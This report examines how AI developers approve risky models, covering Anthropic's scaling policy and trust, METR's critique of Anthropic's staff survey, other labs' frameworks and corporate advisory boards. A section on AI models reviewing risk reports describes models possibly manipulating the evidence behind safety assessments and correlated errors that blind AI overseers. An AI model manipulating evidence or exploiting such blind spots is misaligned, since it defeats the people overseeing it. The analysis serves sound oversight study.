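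In July 2026 Anthropic settled how this definition applies if AI tools triple research productivity but a shortage of computing power cancels out the gain, so that progress continues at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed. The company does not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress. That aim is reasonable, but the same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory, so AI could do a large part of Anthropic's research without triggering that requirement.

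The company also judges for itself whether a model has crossed the line, and this can be a matter of opinion. In February 2026, under an older version of the threshold, Anthropic wrote that ruling it out for its Claude Opus 4.6 model required assessments "more subjective than we would like". (Its evidence included a survey of 16 staff.)

A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The company has less control here, because the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees also receive the full text and can object. Until July, all staff with ordinary security clearance were supposed to receive the full text, but most now get a version with minimal redactions. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the minimum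 of 200 is less than 4% of staff.

The narrower rule on outside review of Anthropic's risk reports probably applies, although a table in the policy seems broader. The table covers Anthropic's plans for models that can automate research, and it includes outside review of the reports with no mention of redactions. But a footnote describes the table as a summary that adds no plans beyond those elsewhere in the policy.

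Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, and Anthropic must then arrange it. Anthropic chooses the reviewers for both requested and compulsory reviews, but the LTBT must approve its choice. The trustees can request a review without showing that a model is highly capable or that the report hides anything, which fills much of the gap left by the compulsory rule. A requested review also gives them a source of information other than the managers they are supposed to check. But these reviews can be private, so if none is published, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees never requested one or requested one and kept it private.

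Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trustees getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the RSO have already approved the report by then, so a critical review comes too late to inform that decision, though it might lead them to change their minds or influence the next one. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trustees consider a report, and may later require this.

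| Who | Who chooses them | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and RSO | The board oversees the chief executive; the policy doesn't specify who appoints the RSO | Approve the risk report and the plans that depend on it |
| Board of directors | The LTBT generally elects a majority; the founders' votes decide the other seats | Usually told afterwards; must approve if comparison with competitors plays a major role |
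| LTBT | Existing trustees elect new ones | Same as the board, and can also request outside review |
| Outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the LTBT's approval | Publish their judgment but can't stop the model |

### How independent is the LTBT?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with its stated mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company considered this insufficient because the law lets directors put the public ahead of profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to put it first. Anthropic therefore decided to let people without a financial stake in the company choose most of its directors.

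The trust is designed to have five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the internet forum LessWrong. Schuett and colleagues recommend filling later vacancies this way, but Anthropic's founders were involved in selecting the first trustees, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Trustees chosen by the founders may choose successors like themselves. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

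Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The LTBT's special share has no claim on profits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't show whether trustees receive a fee or who could change it. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, as loops points out, so outsiders can't check its terms.

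Departing trustees have spoken well of Anthropic. In a statement the company published, Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, praised its leaders' and trustees' commitment to safety. People seldom criticise an organisation in its own announcement of their departure, so this is weak evidence that the trust works. Knowing whether the trustees had ever changed a decision would be more useful.

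#### What the trustees and founders can vote on

The LTBT can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders control the other three seats through a jointly owned company, which also has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use this power, so Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, need support from other founders to use it.

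The trust can have the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors and still lack a majority on the board. In early October 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, loops counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one vacant seat that belonged to the trust. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed about a model. The trustees could have prevented this by filling their vacant seat.

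NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. To stop an ordinary release against his wishes, they would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace directors who refused. The new directors would have their own duties and might weigh the interests of shareholders and the public differently from the trustees. The model could be released before this process finished. The LTBT's power over the board is therefore better suited to changing the company's general direction than to stopping a particular model.

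The prospectus doesn't specify who decides about a particular model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy assigns most of these decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. The board could therefore take away the trustees' right to approve some risk reports or to request outside review, although the trustees can replace most of its members.

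The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, and neither works for Anthropic's management. But neither made his career in AI safety, and the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the committee no role in approving a risk report.

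The LTBT's control of the board also counts as control of the company under Nasdaq rules. This exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement that only independent directors sit on the nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat. The audit and compensation committees have only independent directors.

#### Who can overrule the trustees

When Anthropic set up the trust, it allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required majority was to grow over time. The article describes the amendment power as a failsafe that protects shareholders against the trustees' actions.

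Anthropic's sale of shares to the public changed who holds the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the LTBT. Anthropic created a special class of shares for employees that carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits. thezvi says these shares are distributed almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares that employees have pledged to charity. Outside investors would therefore find it hard to remove the trustees' powers, but the founders and employees, whose work the trustees are supposed to check, could do so if enough of them agreed.

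Some such provision is reasonable, because trustees who elect each other, and whom nobody can remove, could become careless or pursue aims of their own. Employees who have promised much of their wealth to charity also have less to gain personally from a reckless launch than ordinary shareholders do. But because the trustees know the provision exists, they may avoid a decision that would unite the founders and staff against them, even if nobody ever uses it. Stopping an important model could easily be such a decision.

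In November 2023, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the company could lose its chief executive as suddenly as OpenAI had. He defended the structure, saying this couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer was meant for people worried about instability, and would be less reassuring to someone worried that nobody could stop a chief executive who was making a mistake.

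The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even if this hurts the share price in the near term. That makes it harder for shareholders to claim they were misled, but it doesn't show that the company would give up a valuable launch. thezvi argues that the document plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This seems fair on the public evidence, because the trustees have real power over the board but rely on others for technical judgment. Their best remedy for that is their right to request outside review.

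### What happens when AI models do the reviewing

Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with the principles it has published for its models. It warns that once AI can automate research, AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Reviewers would then have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence.

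An AI model could also review the risk report. It could read far more of the underlying data than a human colleague, and it has no shares or salary to protect. But the company trains the model, writes its instructions and can run it again if it doesn't like the result. If the report is about the same model or a closely related one, a hidden fault that makes the model dangerous could also make the reviewer worse at judging the danger.

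Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using a competitor's model as a second reviewer may therefore help less than it appears to.

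Goel and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

The effect on a safety review could be large. Suppose an AI model drafts an analysis and misses 30% of the serious faults in the evidence. A second reviewer with the same ability but independent errors would miss 30% of those, leaving 9% of the faults undetected. If the second reviewer is a similar model that misses 80% of what the first one missed, 24% remain undetected. Running a hundred copies of the model would reduce only random errors, because all the copies would have the same blind spots.

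Both studies relied mainly on test questions with known answers, so their percentages may not hold for risk reports. A company could measure the overlap by planting known faults in draft reports and counting how many both its staff and its models miss.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bases approval on a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Frontier Safety Framework it published in February 2025, a model that reaches one of its thresholds for dangerous misuse can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" has judged the safety case adequate. The framework gave three internal councils as examples of bodies that could review the company's response to a dangerous model: Google DeepMind's councils for the safety of advanced AI and for responsibility and safety more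 broadly, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It listed these as alternatives, so a reader couldn't tell which would decide about a given model, or whether that council's members voted. Google had announced an outside council on AI ethics in 2019 but dissolved it about a week later.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, left the decision to "a leadership team". The researchers and product staff responsible for a model would review the remaining risk, with help from specialists in other fields when needed. The leadership team could then approve the model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. Reviewers have a clear place to report problems, but because Meta didn't identify the team's members, outsiders can't judge whether they are also responsible for launching the product.

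Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 was more specific about the recommendation that decision-makers receive. Staff had to argue that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits of release outweighed the remaining risk. The executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision. Microsoft also placed the framework under its general internal audit and board oversight, though this didn't mean that directors approved each model.

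In August 2025, xAI, founded by Elon Musk, published a Risk Management Framework that relied more on numbers. One condition for releasing a system was that it answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in a test. A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret under pressure than a word like "acceptable", but someone still has to choose the questions, and an easy test would make the limit meaningless. The company said it intended to appoint "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. The framework didn't name a committee or official who had to approve a release.

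At all four companies, people inside the business had the final say, as they usually do at OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the four texts had an equivalent of Anthropic's rule that trustees must approve some risk reports. Companies often rewrite these documents (Anthropic changed its own four times between April and July 2026), so wording from 2025 is a guide to how the companies set up their approvals but may not describe a decision made a year later.

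### How the frameworks scored on governance

Stelling and colleagues' comparison of twelve frameworks, published in December 2025, covered four main subjects: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. The governance criteria included whether someone is responsible for each major risk, whether a senior risk officer can challenge management, and whether a board committee oversees risk.

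The twelve companies scored between 8% and 35% of the available marks. A framework combining the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve considerably by copying each other, but on many points none of them had written down anything adequate.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) both carries out the company's scaling policy and approves decisions under it. A bank or an airline would usually give those two jobs to different people. A framework that names a senior officer for safety should score better than one that names nobody, but the title alone doesn't make the sign-off independent.

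Such scores also depend on the readers' judgment of how fully a vague sentence meets a criterion, and they go out of date quickly. The comparison came out before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so it doesn't cover the change from fixed commitments to risk reports or the powers the LTBT gained in April. The scores cover only written promises, so even a high score can't show that a risk officer has ever refused to approve a model.

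## What did Anthropic's survey of 16 staff show?

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that none of the 16 employees it had surveyed thought its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first answered that it already could, or probably would within three months. Anthropic contacted those five and then counted them with the other eleven, although one had never directly answered the question. The company's conclusion was probably right, but the best evidence for it came from outside the survey.

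### Why Anthropic relied on a survey

At the time, Anthropic's safety framework had a capability threshold for models that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The model might speed up AI research so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk could no longer keep up. Anthropic also saw such a model as an early warning that AI might automate dangerous research in other fields.

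Anthropic had hoped to rule this out with automated tests, since a model that fails at an entry-level researcher's tasks can't replace one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 explains why the tests no longer settled the question. In one test, the model had to make a piece of software run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. On a set of small research projects, it scored 0.61, but only a score below 0.60 would have ruled out the threshold.

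The model still failed a few tests. For instance, when it had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, its program passed 66% of the complex checks, short of the 90% Anthropic required. It passed most of the other tests, but that didn't show that it could do a researcher's job, which involves vague projects that last for weeks. Anthropic therefore asked its staff, and wrote that its decision rested "primarily" on their answers. It called the case for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

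The survey had less effect on the model's safeguards than this suggests. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the framework would have required a certain level of security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Because Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, it prepared a report on that risk anyway. The survey mattered mainly for the public claim that the model had not crossed it.

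### How eleven became sixteen

The 16 participants were technical staff. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this time the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who use a model less may not know what it can do.

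The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

According to Anthropic, several of the last five had given inconsistent answers. Some thought the model would probably fail at week-long tasks even with human help, and some said it had barely raised their own productivity. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had "more pessimistic views upon reflection".

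| | Unlikely (under 50%) | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After the follow-up, as METR would describe it | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic summarised the result | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic disclosed the first answers and the reason for the follow-up in the system card, but near the end of a document more than 200 pages long. In the summary at the front, Anthropic says that none of the 16 believed the model could fully do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful tools. The summary doesn't mention the five first answers or the follow-up. Anthropic repeated the unanimous version in its February risk report.

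Contacting people whose answers contradict each other is sensible, since a survey question about an internal job grade and a three-month forecast is easy to misread. But Anthropic describes doing this only for people who said "likely" or "already possible". If a fifth of participants misread the question, whichever answer they gave, that would include about one of the five in this group and about two of the eleven who said "unlikely". Anthropic could find the first kind of mistake but not the second, so the correction could only move the total towards "unlikely". Asking all 16 to explain their answers would have taken only a few more conversations.

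Anthropic didn't need a unanimous result either. It had set no pass mark in advance, but it expected that a model over the threshold would get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 is arguably fewer than that. Suppose an employee would say "likely" or "already possible" with probability 0.6 about a model that had crossed the threshold, and 0.3 about one that had not. If the answers are independent, the original split is

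(0.3/0.6)⁵ × (0.7/0.4)¹¹ ≈ 15

times as likely for a model below the threshold. The true figure would be lower, because everyone read the same instructions and could have been misled by them together. Still, Anthropic could have published "11 to 5" as its headline and defended the same conclusion, and readers would have known that nearly a third of those asked had at first disagreed.

### What METR found

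METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed the part of the February risk report on automated research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, including the survey questions and an account of the follow-up, under an agreement that let the company veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything.

METR published two versions of its review in May 2026, one about the risk report as it then stood and one that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, and found no critical ones. A significant problem makes a claim meaningfully uncertain without overturning the main conclusion.

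One significant problem was the count. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five "was clearly answering something different" and never directly ruled out the threshold. METR said the company had miscounted "one missing response to a question as a negative response". It proposed saying that one participant didn't directly answer, and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR also noted a minor problem: the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffold, but the risk report left out the word. The omission slightly overstated the result, because someone might doubt that modest improvements would be enough but expect larger ones to succeed. The participants who had confidence in more powerful tools may have held that view.

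METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it dropped them from the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but kept the rest of its criticism.

METR's main objection to the questionnaire was that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered everything from near-certainty that the model would fall short to almost even odds that it wouldn't. METR considered both this and Anthropic's heavy reliance on staff opinion significant problems. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects well, especially when they have spent little time with a model and have to estimate the most that better tools could get out of it.

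METR thought the wording might have nudged people towards answering "unlikely", but rated this as a minor problem. The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 was Anthropic's name for its next level of safeguards), and Anthropic told participants at the start that their answers would help decide whether the model needed that level. METR didn't consider this improper. But the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which revealed the answer the company expected. The sample of 16 was another minor weakness.

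METR rated the follow-up as minor too. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of them. A final count of zero is strong evidence only to the extent that someone who sincerely thought the model was ready would have kept saying so in the conversation.

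METR raised two other significant objections that would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, reasoning that a model unable to automate AI research would presumably be unable to automate dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of AI and expert performance in each field. It also noted that AI could speed up progress dramatically without completely replacing researchers. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while humans chose the direction, every participant could truthfully answer "unlikely" even though the danger might still exist.

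Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model, together with months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped but was not enough by itself.

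Some of that evidence, including months of harmless public use, didn't exist when Anthropic released the model in February. It can show that the conclusion was correct, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time. METR also agreed only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

### What 0 out of 16 can prove

Participants would have ticked "unlikely" whether they thought there was a 1% or a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have accurately reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though their views would not support a claim that the risk is very low, as 16 estimates of 1% would.

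The participants' other answers suggest that they had quite different experiences of the model. Their estimates of their productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work and had sometimes seen it finish a week-long task in less than a day with some human help. They also said it fell short because it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases, and struggled to change its plans in response to new information. These remarks are better evidence about the model than the count, because another researcher could test them.

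The number of participants sets a separate limit. Imagine that Anthropic had drawn the 16 at random from its staff, and that a share p of all staff thought the model met the threshold. The chance that none of them would turn up in the sample is (1 − p)¹⁶. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

Even if the true count was 0 out of 16, up to about 17% of staff could disagree, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Leaving out the person who never directly answered makes the result 0 out of 15 and raises the limit to 18%. If that person would have said yes, the result is 1 out of 16 and the limit is 26%. The first answers, 5 out of 16, are compatible with 11% to 59% of staff.

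Anthropic would have needed 59 participants with no dissenters to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. These figures are also too optimistic, because Anthropic chose participants from particular groups rather than at random.

A larger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely, but not the model's ability. If 17% of employees think a model has crossed a threshold, that doesn't mean there is a 17% chance it has. Those employees might be careless, or they might be the only ones who have tried the model on the right kind of task. Adding participants also wouldn't correct an error shared across their answers, such as one caused by a leading question.

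### What changed afterwards

METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or letting people write down any percentage. It also wanted more participants, neutral wording, and a description of what access participants had to the model and for how long. To rely less on opinion, it suggested tracking how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power and how much it spends on the inputs to research.

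By then Anthropic had already replaced the threshold with the current one, which depends partly on whether AI has helped double the pace of progress. A company can measure that pace, at least roughly, so the current threshold depends less on what employees expect to happen in three months.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic several times more or less concedes an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the autumn, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low, as thezvi summarises it. METR had reached a similar verdict in May.

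METR studied the pace of research directly in a separate investigation published on November 5, 2026. It examined internal data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

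Staff opinion was again part of the evidence. In informal polls on the company's messaging system and in interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The median gain in the Opus 4.6 survey was 100%, or twice as productive. The groups and questions differed, so the increase from 2 to 12 times doesn't measure how much the models improved.

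The figures of 12 times the productivity and roughly twice the progress could both be accurate if the extra work is less valuable, or if something other than staff time limits research. But employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, the kind of error METR warned about in May. In February, Anthropic used its employees' opinions as evidence that a model was not very dangerous. Relying on the November polls alone would have led to a much more alarming conclusion than the benchmark scores support.

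This time the published account included internal disagreements and uncertainty in METR's team, which nevertheless concluded that the rate of improvement had doubled, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, readers could check less of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

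In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it was hard to say by how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

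## Do advisory boards change what companies do?

An advisory board can influence a plan that the company hasn't settled on. Once managers have decided, its advice seems to matter mainly when it becomes public, or when employees, investors or technical problems also give the company reason to follow it. The evidence comes from only four boards, one of which never met.

In all four cases, the company chose the board's members, and the board could not stop a product. The boards differed in what they could see, what they could publish, and how they gave advice.

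| Board | Task | What it could see and publish | How it advised | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's independent reviewers (2016–2018) | Examine all of DeepMind's health work | Could question staff and commission its own checks; published annual reports | Joint reports | Ended the panel when Google took over the work |
| Google's external council (2019) | Advise on questions such as face recognition | Saw nothing, because it never met | Gave no advice | Dissolved it after about a week |
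| Axon's AI ethics board (until 2022) | Advise on products for the police | Saw some product plans in advance; published reports and objections | Voted 8–4 against a trial of armed drones | Announced a more ambitious drone plan, then paused it |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (from 2025) | Advise on healthy use of ChatGPT and Sora | Received company briefings; its advice reached the public through the press | Reportedly opposed erotic chats unanimously | Continued with the plan, then put it on hold |

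### DeepMind, Google and Axon

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, used the records of about 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to develop an app called Streams. The app warns doctors and nurses when a patient's kidneys may be failing. In 2016 DeepMind invited a group of unpaid public figures, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, to examine its health work.

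The reviewers had better access than the other three boards, and a budget of their own. Their first report, in July 2017, included a security test by an outside firm and criticised DeepMind's original agreement with the hospital as unclear. That same week, Britain's data protection regulator found that the hospital had broken the law in how it shared the records. The hospital had to commit to changes after the ruling, but DeepMind was free to ignore its reviewers.

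In 2018 the reviewers asked how DeepMind Health would make money and how separate it would stay from Google. A few months later, Google announced that it would absorb the team behind Streams, and the panel ended. DeepMind explained that the panel suited a British organisation but not a global one, which may be true. The reorganisation was also the kind of change the reviewers had been worried about. They were free to publish what they liked about the company, but the panel existed only as long as the company kept it.

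Google named the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019 and dissolved the council on April 4, before it could give any advice. Schuett and colleagues attribute the collapse to opposition to controversial members. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew.

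Google reasonably wanted a range of political opinions on the council, but it hadn't persuaded its own staff that this person's opinions belonged there. Employees with no formal role in the matter made the company reverse a public decision in nine days. We can't tell from this episode whether Google would have taken the council's advice.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its board for longer and at first followed its advice. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. In 2022 the company asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted 8–4 against it.

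A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. Axon had not consulted the board, according to Schuett and colleagues. The board had rejected a more limited trial with trained police officers, so Axon had good reason to expect it to object.

The board objected publicly, and Axon paused the project within days. Nine members resigned anyway. (Schuett and colleagues count eleven members, although twelve votes were reported on the trial.) Axon later set up a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

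The 8–4 vote against the trial did not prevent the announcement, but the public dispute that followed led to the pause. Members could start that dispute because they were free to speak about their advice. The board effectively ceased to exist as a result. Four members had supported the trial, so the board evidently did not reject every weapon on principle, and this made the majority's opposition more informative.

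### How OpenAI set up its council

OpenAI announced its council on October 14, 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry, child development and the study of how people use computers. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), their role is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The company did not promise to follow their advice, and wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

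OpenAI had informally consulted many of the council's members before appointing them, for instance about parental controls and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It therefore had some idea of how they thought. The announcement mentions regular meetings but no right to see particular documents, no reports by the council and no voting procedure.

The Ars Technica article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* pointed out that the council lacked a suicide prevention expert, which mattered because families were already blaming ChatGPT for suicides. It also reported that OpenAI at first seemed more interested in discussing how ChatGPT could improve people's mental health than in where it needed limits. However, OpenAI was also consulting a separate network of clinicians, some of whom worked in crisis intervention.

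By June 2026 OpenAI's page named only six members. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were no longer listed, and the page didn't explain why. They may have resigned in protest, reached the end of an agreed term or been too busy, so the shorter list isn't evidence of a dispute. But outsiders can't tell whether critics leave a board and supporters stay unless they know why members left.

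### The plan for erotic conversations

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults from December. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Altman defended the plan as a matter of adults' freedom, writing in a post that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He compared the plan to the age limits on films, and said OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently. He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to the Journal.

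OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. All the members reportedly opposed it because they thought that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council that it intended to go ahead despite the objections.

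These two objections call for different remedies. Better age checks would help keep minors out but would do nothing for a lonely adult who becomes dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI's decision to allow only text at first, without erotic images, voice or video, limited the product but didn't fully answer either objection.

OpenAI had already moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March it postponed the launch again. A spokesperson said that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. The Journal published its report on the council's opposition later that month. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

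OpenAI has not cancelled its plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT. In early September 2026, the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still refused requests for explicit sexual content, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed most of the events but not the advice. It announced both the council and the plan, and explained the March delay on the record. A spokesperson then told the Financial Times that the erotic model was "on hold", Business Today (2026) reported. The company also said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

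The Wall Street Journal is the source for the January briefing, the unanimous opposition, the "suicide coach" remark and the company's reply to the council. Its account is specific and consistent with what OpenAI did next, but there are no public minutes to check it against.

It is unclear whether the council voted. The Decoder writes at one point that the members voted unanimously and at another that they "unanimously pushed back". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning from the eight experts but doesn't mention a vote. If the members only discussed the plan, anyone with mild doubts about the majority's view may have kept quiet.

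The Journal also reported that OpenAI's software for estimating users' ages had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI responded that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof, according to Engadget. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, a 12% error rate would give 12 million of them access to erotic chats, and even a 1% rate would give access to a million. A stricter setting would let fewer minors through but lock out more adults by mistake.

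### Did the council stop the plan?

The council was one of several obstacles, and probably not the decisive one. OpenAI missed its December date before the January briefing, so the council's objections can't explain the first delay. After the briefing, the company kept working on the feature for about two months, and it would probably have stopped sooner if it had regarded its advisers' unanimous opposition as decisive.

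The technical problems were serious enough that they could have caused a delay on their own. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers struggled to make the models produce it reliably. When trained on data that included sexual material, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The age checks weren't good enough either.

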